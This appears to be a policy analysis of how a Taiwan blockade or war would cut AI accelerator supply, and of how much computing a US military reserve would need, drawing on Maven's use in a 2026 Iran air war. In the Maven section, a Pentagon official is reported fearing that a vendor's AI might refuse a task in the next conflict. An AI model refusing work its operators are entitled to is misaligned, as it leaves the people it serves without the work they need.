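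The fabs also need electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates almost half its power from liquefied natural gas, which is hard to store because it has to stay at about −160°C. The law requires a stock equal to 11 days of normal use, rising to 14 days in 2027. If power stations burned gas at a quarter of the usual rate, 11 days' worth would last 44 days. TSMC uses roughly 9 percent of the island's electricity, so the government could probably keep the fabs running for some weeks on coal, renewables and the remaining gas. But it would have to cut off other users, and the chips might not be able to leave the island.

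Helium is a smaller problem, but it is hard to stockpile. Fabs use it to cool wafers and find leaks, and for some of these jobs they have no good substitute. Suppliers ship it as a liquid in insulated containers, where it slowly warms and begins to escape after about six weeks. Recycling helps fabs make their supply last longer.

The Iran war of 2026 partly tested both dependencies. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route for gas and helium from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas and a similar share of the world's helium. TSMC's sales kept rising anyway, by about 17 percent from the second quarter to the third. In July the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, a think tank, judged that strong exports and investment were partly offsetting the shock (Chuang 2026, *TIER says Taiwan exports and investment can help absorb geopolitical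 shocks*), but it also warned of volatile energy and commodity prices. An April analysis summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecast that even a prolonged Hormuz crisis would slow some data center construction but probably not derail the growth of computing.

This is reassuring about distant wars but is weak evidence about a blockade. Taiwan's ports stayed open, so it could still buy gas from Australia, the United States and others, and the disruption mainly raised the prices it paid. A blockade would stop shipments from every seller, whatever price Taiwan offered.

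If the blockade ended without damage, production could resume fairly soon, though not immediately. Samsung's plant in Austin took about six weeks to return to near-normal output after the 2021 winter storm, even though it had working suppliers and the city around it was safe. TSMC would have to restart many fabs at the same time and scrap many of its partly finished wafers. A new leading-edge wafer then takes three months or more to finish. A two-month blockade could therefore interrupt supply for about half a year.

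### An invasion that leaves the fabs idle

Fighting on the island would probably stop production within days, even if no missile hit a fab. Engineers would flee or report for military service, the power grid would be a target, and airlines would stay away. Victor Shih, a China scholar at the University of California, expects military action to immediately suspend or destroy 60 to 70 percent of world chip production, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. His estimate looks high for chips overall, since Taiwan has closer to half of foundry capacity, but it is too low for accelerators.

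Supply after the war would depend on who won. If Taiwan held out, TSMC could restart intact fabs in the months after the fighting, provided enough of its engineers remained. If China took the island, it would hold the buildings but would still need TSMC's staff, as well as spare parts, software and service engineers from ASML and from American and Japanese toolmakers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that much of TSMC's edge lies in what its engineers know, some of which only a few people know, and that China would struggle to get the engineers to cooperate.

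So China might gain little from the fabs, at least for some years, but the United States would have to treat them as lost. Even if Beijing got them working again, it would decide who received the chips and might well reserve them for its own companies.

### Destruction of the fabs

According to the same essay, one side or the other would likely destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing in a shooting war. China could do so by accident or to deny chips to the United States. Taiwan or the United States could sabotage the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands, and some proposals would also evacuate key engineers. The immediate effect on customers would be the same as in an invasion, but the destroyed fabs could not be restarted.

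Replacing Taiwan's lost production would be slow. Even in peacetime, Samsung's first fab in Taylor, Texas, will have taken about five years from groundbreaking to mass production if it meets its 2027 target. After a war, every chipmaker would order machines from the same few suppliers at once. Nobody has rebuilt an industry of this kind from scratch, but five years seems optimistic for restoring Taiwan's full output.

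Accelerators need only a small share of the world's advanced logic dies, so their supply might recover sooner than that of other chips if surviving fabs in the United States and South Korea switched some production from phone chips to accelerators. TSMC's Arizona fab could do this most easily because it already makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies, but it would have nowhere to package them. Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who runs the defense business of the software company Palantir, notes that TSMC does not expect to open its Arizona packaging plant until 2029 (聯合新聞網's *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」*). Samsung and Intel have their own packaging lines, but a design made for TSMC's process needs substantial rework before another foundry can make it, which often takes more than a year.

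The first year after destruction would therefore bring very few new accelerators, and perhaps the second year too.

### What would be left running

None of these events would directly damage the accelerators already in data centers abroad. This installed base is large and recent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The range reflects uncertainty about how long buyers take to install what they receive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a total of 17.1 million, apparently from an earlier edition of the same data.

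Growth has slowed but is still very fast. The base tripled in 2025, and it grew 2.6-fold over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI calculates that the amount sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

These figures allow a simple stock-and-flow estimate, where the stock is the installed base and the flow is new deliveries. Let S be the base when the cut-off begins, g the factor by which it would have grown in a year, and f the share of accelerators that fail each year. After t years:

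expected base = S × gᵗ

base after a cut-off = S × (1 − f)ᵗ

Epoch AI's figures imply that companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. At growth of 2.6 times a year, the total would reach about 31 million by mid-2026. If deliveries had stopped then and no accelerators failed, buyers would still have 31 million a year later, or 38 percent of the roughly 81 million they had expected. If the total had been on course to triple, as in 2025, they would have a third of what they had expected. The table also shows the effect of a tenth of the accelerators failing each year, a rate chosen for illustration.

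| Yearly growth without a cut-off | Expected base after one year | Share left after one year, no failures | Share left after one year, 10% failing | Share left after two years, 10% failing a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 62 million | 50% | 45% | 20% |
| 2.6× | 81 million | 38% | 35% | 12% |
| 3× | 93 million | 33% | 30% | 9% |

Most of the gap comes from accelerators that are never made. If 10 percent of existing accelerators failed, the world would still have about 28 million H100-equivalents after a year, enough to run all or nearly all of what it ran when the war began. The installed base has grown since mid-2026, but the percentages don't depend on its size.

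The number of accelerators in use would still grow at first, because buyers would be installing chips they had already received. At 2.6-fold growth a year, one quarter's deliveries raise the total by about 27 percent, so if installation takes three months, the backlog would add about that much. The backlog may be smaller today, since CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

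Surviving production would help more than its size suggests. If factories outside the war zone delivered a tenth of the planned additions, the base would reach 36 million after a year, about 45 percent of the expected level, instead of 31 million.

H100-equivalents probably understate the loss for companies that run AI agents, because this work depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, where the newest accelerators have improved most. On Epoch AI's separate index for this kind of work, capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Nvidia's GB300 does eight times as much as its older H200, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Another year of 4.6-fold growth is unlikely, because the capacity sold in the second quarter of 2026 was only 3.3 times that sold a year earlier. But at either rate, a one-year cut-off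 would leave agent users with 22 to 30 percent of the capacity they expected. The index estimates what the hardware could do, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

A cut-off would most affect the companies that plan to grow fastest. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. After a cut-off, it could expand only by taking over machines that someone else was using. There would be many such machines, since the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. But competition for them would be expensive, and armed forces would be bidding too. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30 percent in early 2026, even while supply was still growing quickly.

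### How much would the world economy lose?

Most estimates of the cost of a war cover chips of every kind, as well as trade and finance. The best known is from Bloomberg Economics, which in January 2024 put the cost at $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* explains that this estimate combines the effects of lost chips, new trade barriers and falling financial markets. Bloomberg's economists used OECD input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to find which sectors would have to cut production for lack of chips. Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) gives separate results for an invasion and a blockade.

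Later estimates are in the same range but differ on who suffers most. A February 2026 analysis in Insurance Journal estimates that in the first year of a war, GDP would fall by 10.9 percent in the European Union, 14.7 percent in Japan and 23 percent in South Korea, all far more than in the United States. Bloomberg's newer estimate, reported in TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026), puts the European Union's first-year loss at about $2 trillion, with Germany the worst-hit member. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, expects a blockade to cost $2.7 trillion and shrink Taiwan's own economy by nearly 40 percent. Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression* describes a confidential report on losing Taiwan's chips that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, commissioned in 2022.

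| Source | Scenario | World output | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024, in Invezz | Invasion | −10.2% | −16.7% | −6.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024, in Invezz | Blockade | −5% | −8.9% | −3.3% |
| Insurance Journal, February 2026 | War | no figure | −11% | −6.6% |
| Bloomberg, 2026, in TechNews | US-China war | more than −8% | no figure | no figure |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, in Vision of Humanity | Blockade | −2.8% | −7% | no figure |
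| Industry report of 2022, in Ground News | Loss of Taiwan's chips | no figure | −16% | −11% |

Oddly, the industry report estimates a larger US loss from missing chips alone than Bloomberg does from an entire war. The association was lobbying for subsidies in 2022, so its figure warrants some caution, but the two studies may also use different assumptions about how easily companies could find other chips.

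The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue that chip-using industries might have to forgo. These figures don't belong in the table because revenue is not GDP. A carmaker's sales, for example, include the parts it bought from other companies. Rhodium cautions that key data on chip supply chains are not public and that the knock-on effects are very hard to estimate.

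Bloomberg's 2024 study used trade data from 2018, long before the AI boom, so it doesn't reflect current spending on accelerators. Spending on AI chips and data centers has since approached $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of American GDP, and much of it would stop if there were no accelerators to install. The effect on stock markets could also be greater now that so many share prices depend on AI. BCA Research, an investment research firm, models a 40 percent fall in the S&P 500 in a full war and a 10 percent fall in a blockade. All these percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and the American ones may well be too low.

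### Does dependence on Taiwan deter an attack?

Losses on this scale are the basis of the "silicon shield" argument, which holds that Taiwan's fabs help protect the island because China would badly damage its own economy by stopping them and the United States has a strong reason to defend them. A war would also disrupt China's wider trade, nearly $1.3 trillion of which passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank.

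*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from making chips. The controls keep the best Taiwanese accelerators out of China, so China has less to lose if production stops, while the United States has more to lose because its lead in AI depends largely on them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI would decide the balance of power and that they were falling hopelessly behind, cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States more than China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues more generally that a state may sabotage a rival's AI projects or attack its data centers if it fears the rival will soon gain an unbeatable advantage from AI. Chip fabs would be obvious targets too.

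Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics, rather than chips, to dominate China's decision about whether to go to war. They point to China's weak economy, doubts about the readiness of its army, and the possibility that Beijing regards talk of human-level AI as hype.

The shield may also be stronger than their argument implies. Export controls cover advanced accelerators but not most of the other chips China buys from Taiwan, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A cut-off also wouldn't erase America's lead. About 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, so a freeze would leave the United States with roughly seven times as much. At its late-2025 rate of about half a million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need decades to close that gap, though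 its output could grow. An attack makes more sense as a way to stop the gap from widening, which might be reason enough for a leader who expected the next few years of growth to be decisive.

People who accept that the shield matters still disagree about building fabs elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see a "shrinking window of opportunity" for China. They doubt the United States can gain real independence from Taiwan before 2030, and once it does, an attack would achieve much less. That gives Beijing a reason to act early. Gallagher also thinks China may soon see not taking Taiwan as worse than taking it, and he imagines a blockade in 2027 followed by an invasion. He would shorten the period of danger by speeding up TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan, while selling Taiwan more weapons and preparing sanctions.

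Critics of moving chip production to the United States, especially those in Taiwan, often object that America would have less reason to defend the island if it had its own fabs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats dependence on Taiwan as partly an asset, and says Washington should use it to make the business case for stability both at home and in Beijing. Every fab that moves abroad weakens that case a little. But this dependence deters an attack only while China shares it. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that if China stops relying on Taiwanese manufacturing well before the United States does, America will be much more vulnerable to any disruption there. In that case, delaying American fabs would be riskier than building them.

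The disagreement is partly about timing. New fabs may raise the risk of war during construction and lower China's potential gain from it once they are running. Their effect on America's willingness to fight is harder to judge, but it is probably smaller than the objection suggests. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. A reserve of finished accelerators would avoid some of the timing problem, because a government could fill it in less time than it takes to build a fab.

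## How much computing would a war reserve have to supply?

How long it would take to fill such a reserve depends on its size, which could be anywhere from a few hundred accelerators to several hundred thousand. The size depends mostly on how the armed forces would use them. Running existing models in operations, for instance to find targets in drone video or summarize intelligence reports, would need the fewest. In a longer war, the forces would also have to retrain those models as the enemy changed its equipment and tactics. Training new models fast enough to keep pace with a rival's frontier models, the most capable at a given time, would need by far the most.

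### Maven in the Iran war

The best public evidence on operations comes from the American air war against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, which began on February 28, 2026. Its planners relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the contractor Palantir. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets. An operator picks one, and the software compares the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. Large language models answer questions, suggest courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

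CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The total after 38 days was about 13,000.

In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reported that Maven's "daily AI data consumption" rose eightfold during the war and its number of users rose fourfold (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He did not define the unit of consumption or give a starting level. The phrase probably covers all the data that went through the AI tools, including images and video. If both increases apply to the same group of people, the average user consumed about twice as much data as before.

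The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a think tank, cites a peak of 20 billion tokens a day. The figure comes from a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The article describes tokens as mathematical operations, but a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, and a large model performs billions of operations to process each one. The figure therefore covers only language models. The spokesperson also said that peak daily use had risen 4,425 percent from one month to the next, or about 45-fold, which puts the earlier peak at about 440 million tokens.

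At a conference the same month, Stanley gave another figure of 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows", meaning work done by AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. The agents probably accounted for only part of Maven's total. If 894 million was the total for a typical day, Maven's busiest day used 22 times as many tokens.

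All of these figures measure how much the staff used the tools, which may be more than they needed. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. Breaking Defense also reports that strikes on the first day killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because of out-of-date intelligence, which more accelerators would not have corrected. In a shortage, commanders could also drop less urgent work first, so the 20 billion tokens are better read as wartime demand than as the minimum the military would need.

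### From tokens to accelerators

Twenty billion tokens a day is an average of about 231,000 tokens a second. That would take about 230 accelerators if each handled 1,000 tokens a second, or about 2,300 if each handled 100.

The Pentagon has not said which rate is closer to the truth, but a rough calculation shows what each one implies. A model does about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers it learned in training. If N is the number of parameters in use, R the accelerator's peak rate of arithmetic and u the share of that peak it achieves, then

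tokens per second = u × R / (2 × N)

An H100 can do about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. If it achieves 10 percent of that, to allow for time spent waiting for memory, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would run at 1,000 tokens a second, and one that uses a trillion would run at 100. The share achieved varies a lot in practice. Accelerators process long documents much more efficiently than they generate answers, so if most of Maven's tokens came from input documents, the true number of accelerators was probably toward the low end.

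The requirement rises further because planners do not spread their work evenly over the day and because a system that people depend on in combat needs a backup. If the busiest hour ran at three times the daily average and a second site duplicated the first, the requirement would be six times as large, or about 1,400 to 14,000 accelerators. Even 14,000 is less than 0.05 percent of the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents that companies worldwide had probably bought by mid-2026.

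The token count leaves out computer vision, for which the Pentagon has published no workload. A typical object detector might need 200 billion operations for a small video frame, or 6 trillion a second at 30 frames a second. At 10 percent of its peak, one H100 could process about 33 such feeds. A 4K frame has about 20 times as many pixels, so the same accelerator could process only one or two feeds at full resolution, and a thousand 4K feeds would take about 600 accelerators. Vision would therefore add to the total without changing its order of magnitude, unless the forces analyzed far more than a thousand such feeds.

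The cost is modest by military standards. Forkast, a news site, reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,400 a month for each GPU. At that rate, 2,300 accelerators would cost $19 million a month, although secure facilities would cost extra.

Stanley said his biggest fear was whether computing could keep up with demand, probably because Maven's language models run on classified networks, which can use only the small part of the country's computing that the government has cleared for secret work. The models must also be cleared for those networks. When the war began, Maven depended on one company, Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use was reaching a crisis. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describing his alarm that the software might fail or refuse a task in the next such fight. The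 Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI products on classified networks.

### Retraining models during a war

Stanley's testimony gives two examples of retraining: teaching a model to recognize a particular region's equipment, and teaching it the local dialects in intercepted communications. Engineers would usually do this by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on a relatively small set of new data.

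Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

operations = 6 × N × D

Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 does about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and training runs often achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a hundred H100s would finish in about 42 hours, and a thousand in about four. Vision models are usually much smaller and would take less time.

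Collecting and labeling the new examples may well take longer than the training. If the enemy repaints its vehicles or fields a new jammer, analysts first have to notice the change, gather enough images or recordings, and label them correctly, work that extra accelerators do little to speed up.

But a government might also want to retrain a trillion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of classified text. By the formula, that would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times as many as the smaller example. The job would take almost six months on 1,000 H100s, which is too long for most wars, and about 25 days on 7,000. A reserve for retraining might therefore need a few hundred accelerators or several thousand, depending mainly on how large the updates are and how soon commanders want them.

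### Keeping pace with a rival's frontier models

The computing required for frontier models depends on how much the rival has. For a sense of scale, CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes one leading company, xAI, building training clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs near Memphis, with gigawatt-scale power supplies. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world total. If Beijing put a tenth of those into a single effort, the United States would need about 200,000 to match it.

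American companies already have many times that number, so the main questions for the US government are who controls the machines and whether the companies would keep training new models during a war. A government without large AI companies at home would have to buy or rent the whole amount and would also need the engineers.

Some wars would also end before a new frontier model was ready. Training and testing one generally takes months, and the air war against Iran lasted 38 days. In a war that short, a state would do better to use its accelerators to run the models it already has. Frontier training matters more if the war is long, or if a blockade continues for a long time without much fighting while both sides keep developing AI. It would matter most to leaders who expected a lead of a few months in AI to be decisive.

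### AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's plan for its own computing, AI Arsenal, covers all three jobs. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the fiscal year 2027 request would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, all cleared for highly classified work, and for their first GPUs. Officials want these to replace the GPU clusters that different parts of the department have bought one at a time.

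Stanley's testimony divides the plan into three tiers by electric power, without giving numbers of accelerators. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Doubling that to cover the rest of the data center gives 1.4 kilowatts per H100, or about 700 H100s per megawatt (MW).

| Tier | Power of each site | Approximate number of H100s | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National centers | 100 MW or more | 71,000 or more | Training the largest models on classified data |
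| 2. Regional centers | 10 MW or more | 7,100 or more | Fine-tuning models and serving regional commands |
| 3. Tactical modules | Up to 1 MW | Up to 700 | Analyzing video and signals near the front, without a network if necessary |

The Pentagon would buy newer accelerators than the H100. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, for example, is rated at up to 1,400 watts, so a 100 MW site would hold only about 36,000 of them. Each does more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the site would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, close to the figure in the table.

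A regional center with 7,100 H100s could have run Maven's language models on the busiest day of the Iran war, even if each chip generated only 100 tokens a second. It could also finish the smaller retraining run described above in about 35 minutes. The national centers look much less adequate for their purpose. A site at the 100 MW minimum has a tenth of the power of a one-gigawatt cluster. The Pentagon could train useful models on classified data there, but it would need a much larger site to keep up with the frontier.

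### The money and Congress

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) requests $46 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). AI Arsenal is the largest part, at $29.5 billion for equipment. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, would get another $12.3 billion for operations and $4.2 billion for equipment. The budget documents do not give the number of accelerators the money would buy. At the price Google pays SpaceX, $29.5 billion would rent about 290,000 GPUs for a year or 73,000 for four years, roughly enough to fill one or two national centers.

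The administration put all $46 billion into a $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. This was risky for a new program. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the $4.2 billion line had received nothing in 2025 or 2026 and had no regular funding for 2027.

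The gamble has gone badly. In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation framework with only $60 billion for defense (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The House adopted it by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on a framework before the November midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress from January. On December 5, White House budget director Russell Vought acknowledged that reconciliation was probably a dead end (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*). He said the White House was looking at other ways to get the money.

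The regular budget could supply some of the money. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee wants to move almost $69 billion from the reconciliation request into its annual defense bill. But *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense program and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. If all of this comes out of the $69 billion, only about $13 billion is left for everything else, less than half of the AI Arsenal request.

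Some of the committee's objections are to the method of funding and would apply to a computing program as much as to missiles. The committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after it passed. Reconciliation money also arrives once, while accelerators need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement.

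*Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that a House defense bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases. AI Arsenal's national centers would stand on such bases, beside new power plants.

By early December 2026, Congress had provided none of the money. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by November 30, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were considering combining another temporary measure with the annual defense policy bill and money to replace munitions. Temporary funding normally continues existing programs and bars new ones unless Congress makes an exception. Representative Joe Courtney expected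 the next measure to last into March, with exceptions for urgent needs. AI Arsenal could therefore go unfunded for half the fiscal year even if it eventually gets some money, and new facilities usually take three to five years, according to Stanley's testimony. In the meantime, the Pentagon plans to use capacity that companies already have.

### The spy agencies' chips

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the White House had approved a separate, confidential plan to spend $9 billion on advanced chips for the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. According to Key4biz's Italian summary of that report, *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence*, a chip shortage had kept the agencies from testing or using some of the newest models on their classified networks. At Google's rental price, $9 billion would rent about 90,000 GPUs for a year.

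The agencies mainly want Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power. Their classified networks must be physically separate from the public internet, so they cannot use an ordinary commercial data center. Even if Congress approved the money immediately, Amazon and other suppliers would take a long time to build suitable facilities. Cybersecurity Italia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA* adds that the administration was shifting $800 million from elsewhere in the budget to get some capacity sooner, and that the agencies had invested too little in such facilities in the past.

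The United States has more accelerators than any other country, but its spy agencies still ran short in peacetime because they had too few secure places to put them. A stockpile of GPUs would not have solved this, and a war reserve could face the same problem.

### Why a war with China could need far more

SCSP argues that a war with China would require far more computing than the Pentagon plans to have, and it proposes arranging access to commercial data centers in advance. The summary of its proposal doesn't estimate how much, but the Iran figures make it possible to test the claim.

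Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026, and Stanley wants to extend tools of this kind to over three million people across the department. On the peak day, Maven's users averaged about 400,000 tokens each, more than the 250,000 that Breaking Defense gives for a heavy individual user of commercial AI. The table shows the demand from three million people at the Maven average. The last column includes the sixfold allowance for busy hours and a backup site.

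| Daily workload | Tokens a day | Accelerators at 1,000 tokens a second | Accelerators at 100 tokens a second | At 100 tokens a second, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the Iran war | 20 billion | 230 | 2,300 | 14,000 |
| Ten times the peak | 200 billion | 2,300 | 23,000 | 139,000 |
| Three million users at the peak rate | 1.2 trillion | 14,000 | 139,000 | 833,000 |

The last row is an extreme case, since a clerk or mechanic is unlikely to use as many tokens as an officer planning air strikes. But agents can use tokens without anyone typing. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents by May. Peak use of Maven grew 45-fold in about a month, so a tenfold increase over the Iran peak seems quite possible even without many new users.

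A war with China would also give the models more to do. China's forces are much larger than Iran's, and American commanders would have to track ships, aircraft and missile launchers across a large part of the Pacific. They would probably want more video analyzed, more plans compared and faster retraining as Chinese units adapted. An accelerator can process tokens every day until it fails, so a longer war would not use up accelerators the way it uses up missiles. But there would be more time for machines to fail and for retraining and frontier work to become important.

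An enemy can also destroy the machines. Stanley testified that Iran attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in the war. China has far more missiles, and it could also cut the cables and satellite links that connect forces in the Pacific to data centers at home. The United States would then need spare capacity in several places, including expendable modules close to the fighting.

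Whether SCSP is right depends on which of these demands it has in mind. At 100 tokens a second per accelerator, one national center with 71,000 H100s could handle about 30 times the Iran peak, or five times the peak after applying the sixfold allowance. If Congress funded AI Arsenal, it would probably be enough for a larger version of the Iran campaign. It would fall short if agents spread through the whole department, and it would be far too small for a contest over frontier models. Without the funding, the Pentagon might struggle to meet even the demand of a larger Iran campaign.

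The Pentagon has not published its own estimate of how much computing such a war would need. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Senate's version of the annual defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to forecast AI demand across the department and to brief Congress starting on September 15, 2027.

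## Can accelerators be stockpiled like oil?

The high estimate, with allowances, for running Maven's language models on the busiest day of the Iran war is 14,000 accelerators. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of a recent Nvidia accelerator, a reserve of that size would cost the Pentagon $560 million, less than 2 percent of the AI Arsenal request. The Pentagon could store the accelerators in a warehouse until it needed them, much as the Department of Energy stores crude oil in salt caverns along the Gulf Coast.

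Unlike oil, to which OpenAI has also compared computing, accelerators quickly become outdated. A barrel of crude from 2016 is about as useful as a new one. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 accelerator, the P100, for about 5.5 times the price.

### Oil, discontinued chips and accelerators

The United States set up its Strategic Petroleum Reserve after the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. Crude keeps for decades in salt caverns, which cost well under a dollar a barrel each year to run. In a severe shortage the president can order a sale. The government can also lend oil to refiners, who later return it with extra barrels. A refinery can use each barrel only once, so planners measure the reserve in days of imports. An accelerator keeps working for years after its release, so a reserve of accelerators is more like a mothballed fleet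 than an oil reserve.

The armed forces already stockpile other kinds of chips, because weapons stay in service much longer than chips stay in production. When a manufacturer discontinues a part, it usually lets customers place a final order, known as a last-time buy. The trade publication I-Connect007 estimates that about 70 percent of the components in a product with a long design cycle are discontinued, or close to it, by the time assembly begins. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, the final chapter of a report on chips and Taiwan, notes that the Pentagon recently bought a lifetime supply of chips for one key weapons platform.

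The buyer of such a supply has to guess how many parts will fail over several decades. Rochester Electronics, which stores and sells discontinued chips, explains in Altium's *Straight From the Source* that many customers lack the money to buy enough parts or the space to store them. Electronics Sourcing points out that others buy too many and scrap the rest. But the parts hardly lose value for their owner as technology advances, because a radar built around a 1990s processor would need a redesign to use a faster one. People who run AI models, by contrast, can nearly always use a faster accelerator.

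| | Crude oil | Discontinued chips | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value in storage | Little, apart from swings in the oil price | Little while the weapon stays in service | About 30% a year |
| Other yearly costs | Capital and cavern upkeep | Capital and dry storage | Capital and dry storage |
| Release | Sale or loan to refiners | Withdrawal as old parts fail | Installation in a powered data center |
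| After release | Used up at once | Works until it fails | Works until it fails |

### How fast accelerators become obsolete

Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the same amount of computing costs 1/1.49 as much a year later, a fall of 33 percent. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found growth of about 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic across Nvidia's releases from the mid-2000s through 2025, which implies a fall of 29 percent. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a stored accelerator loses 30 percent of its value a year.

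Stockpiled accelerators lose value at an uneven rate. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The share of spending tracked by Epoch AI that went to the H100 and the closely related H200 fell from 71 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 1 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A government that had standardized its reserve on the H100 would soon have owned a model that almost nobody was still buying new.

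Memory improves far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by about 9 percent a year and memory speed per dollar by about 8 percent. Generating text with a large model often depends mainly on memory. For such work, a stored accelerator might lose only about 8 percent of its value in a year. The steep rise in memory prices in 2026 may have slowed the loss further.

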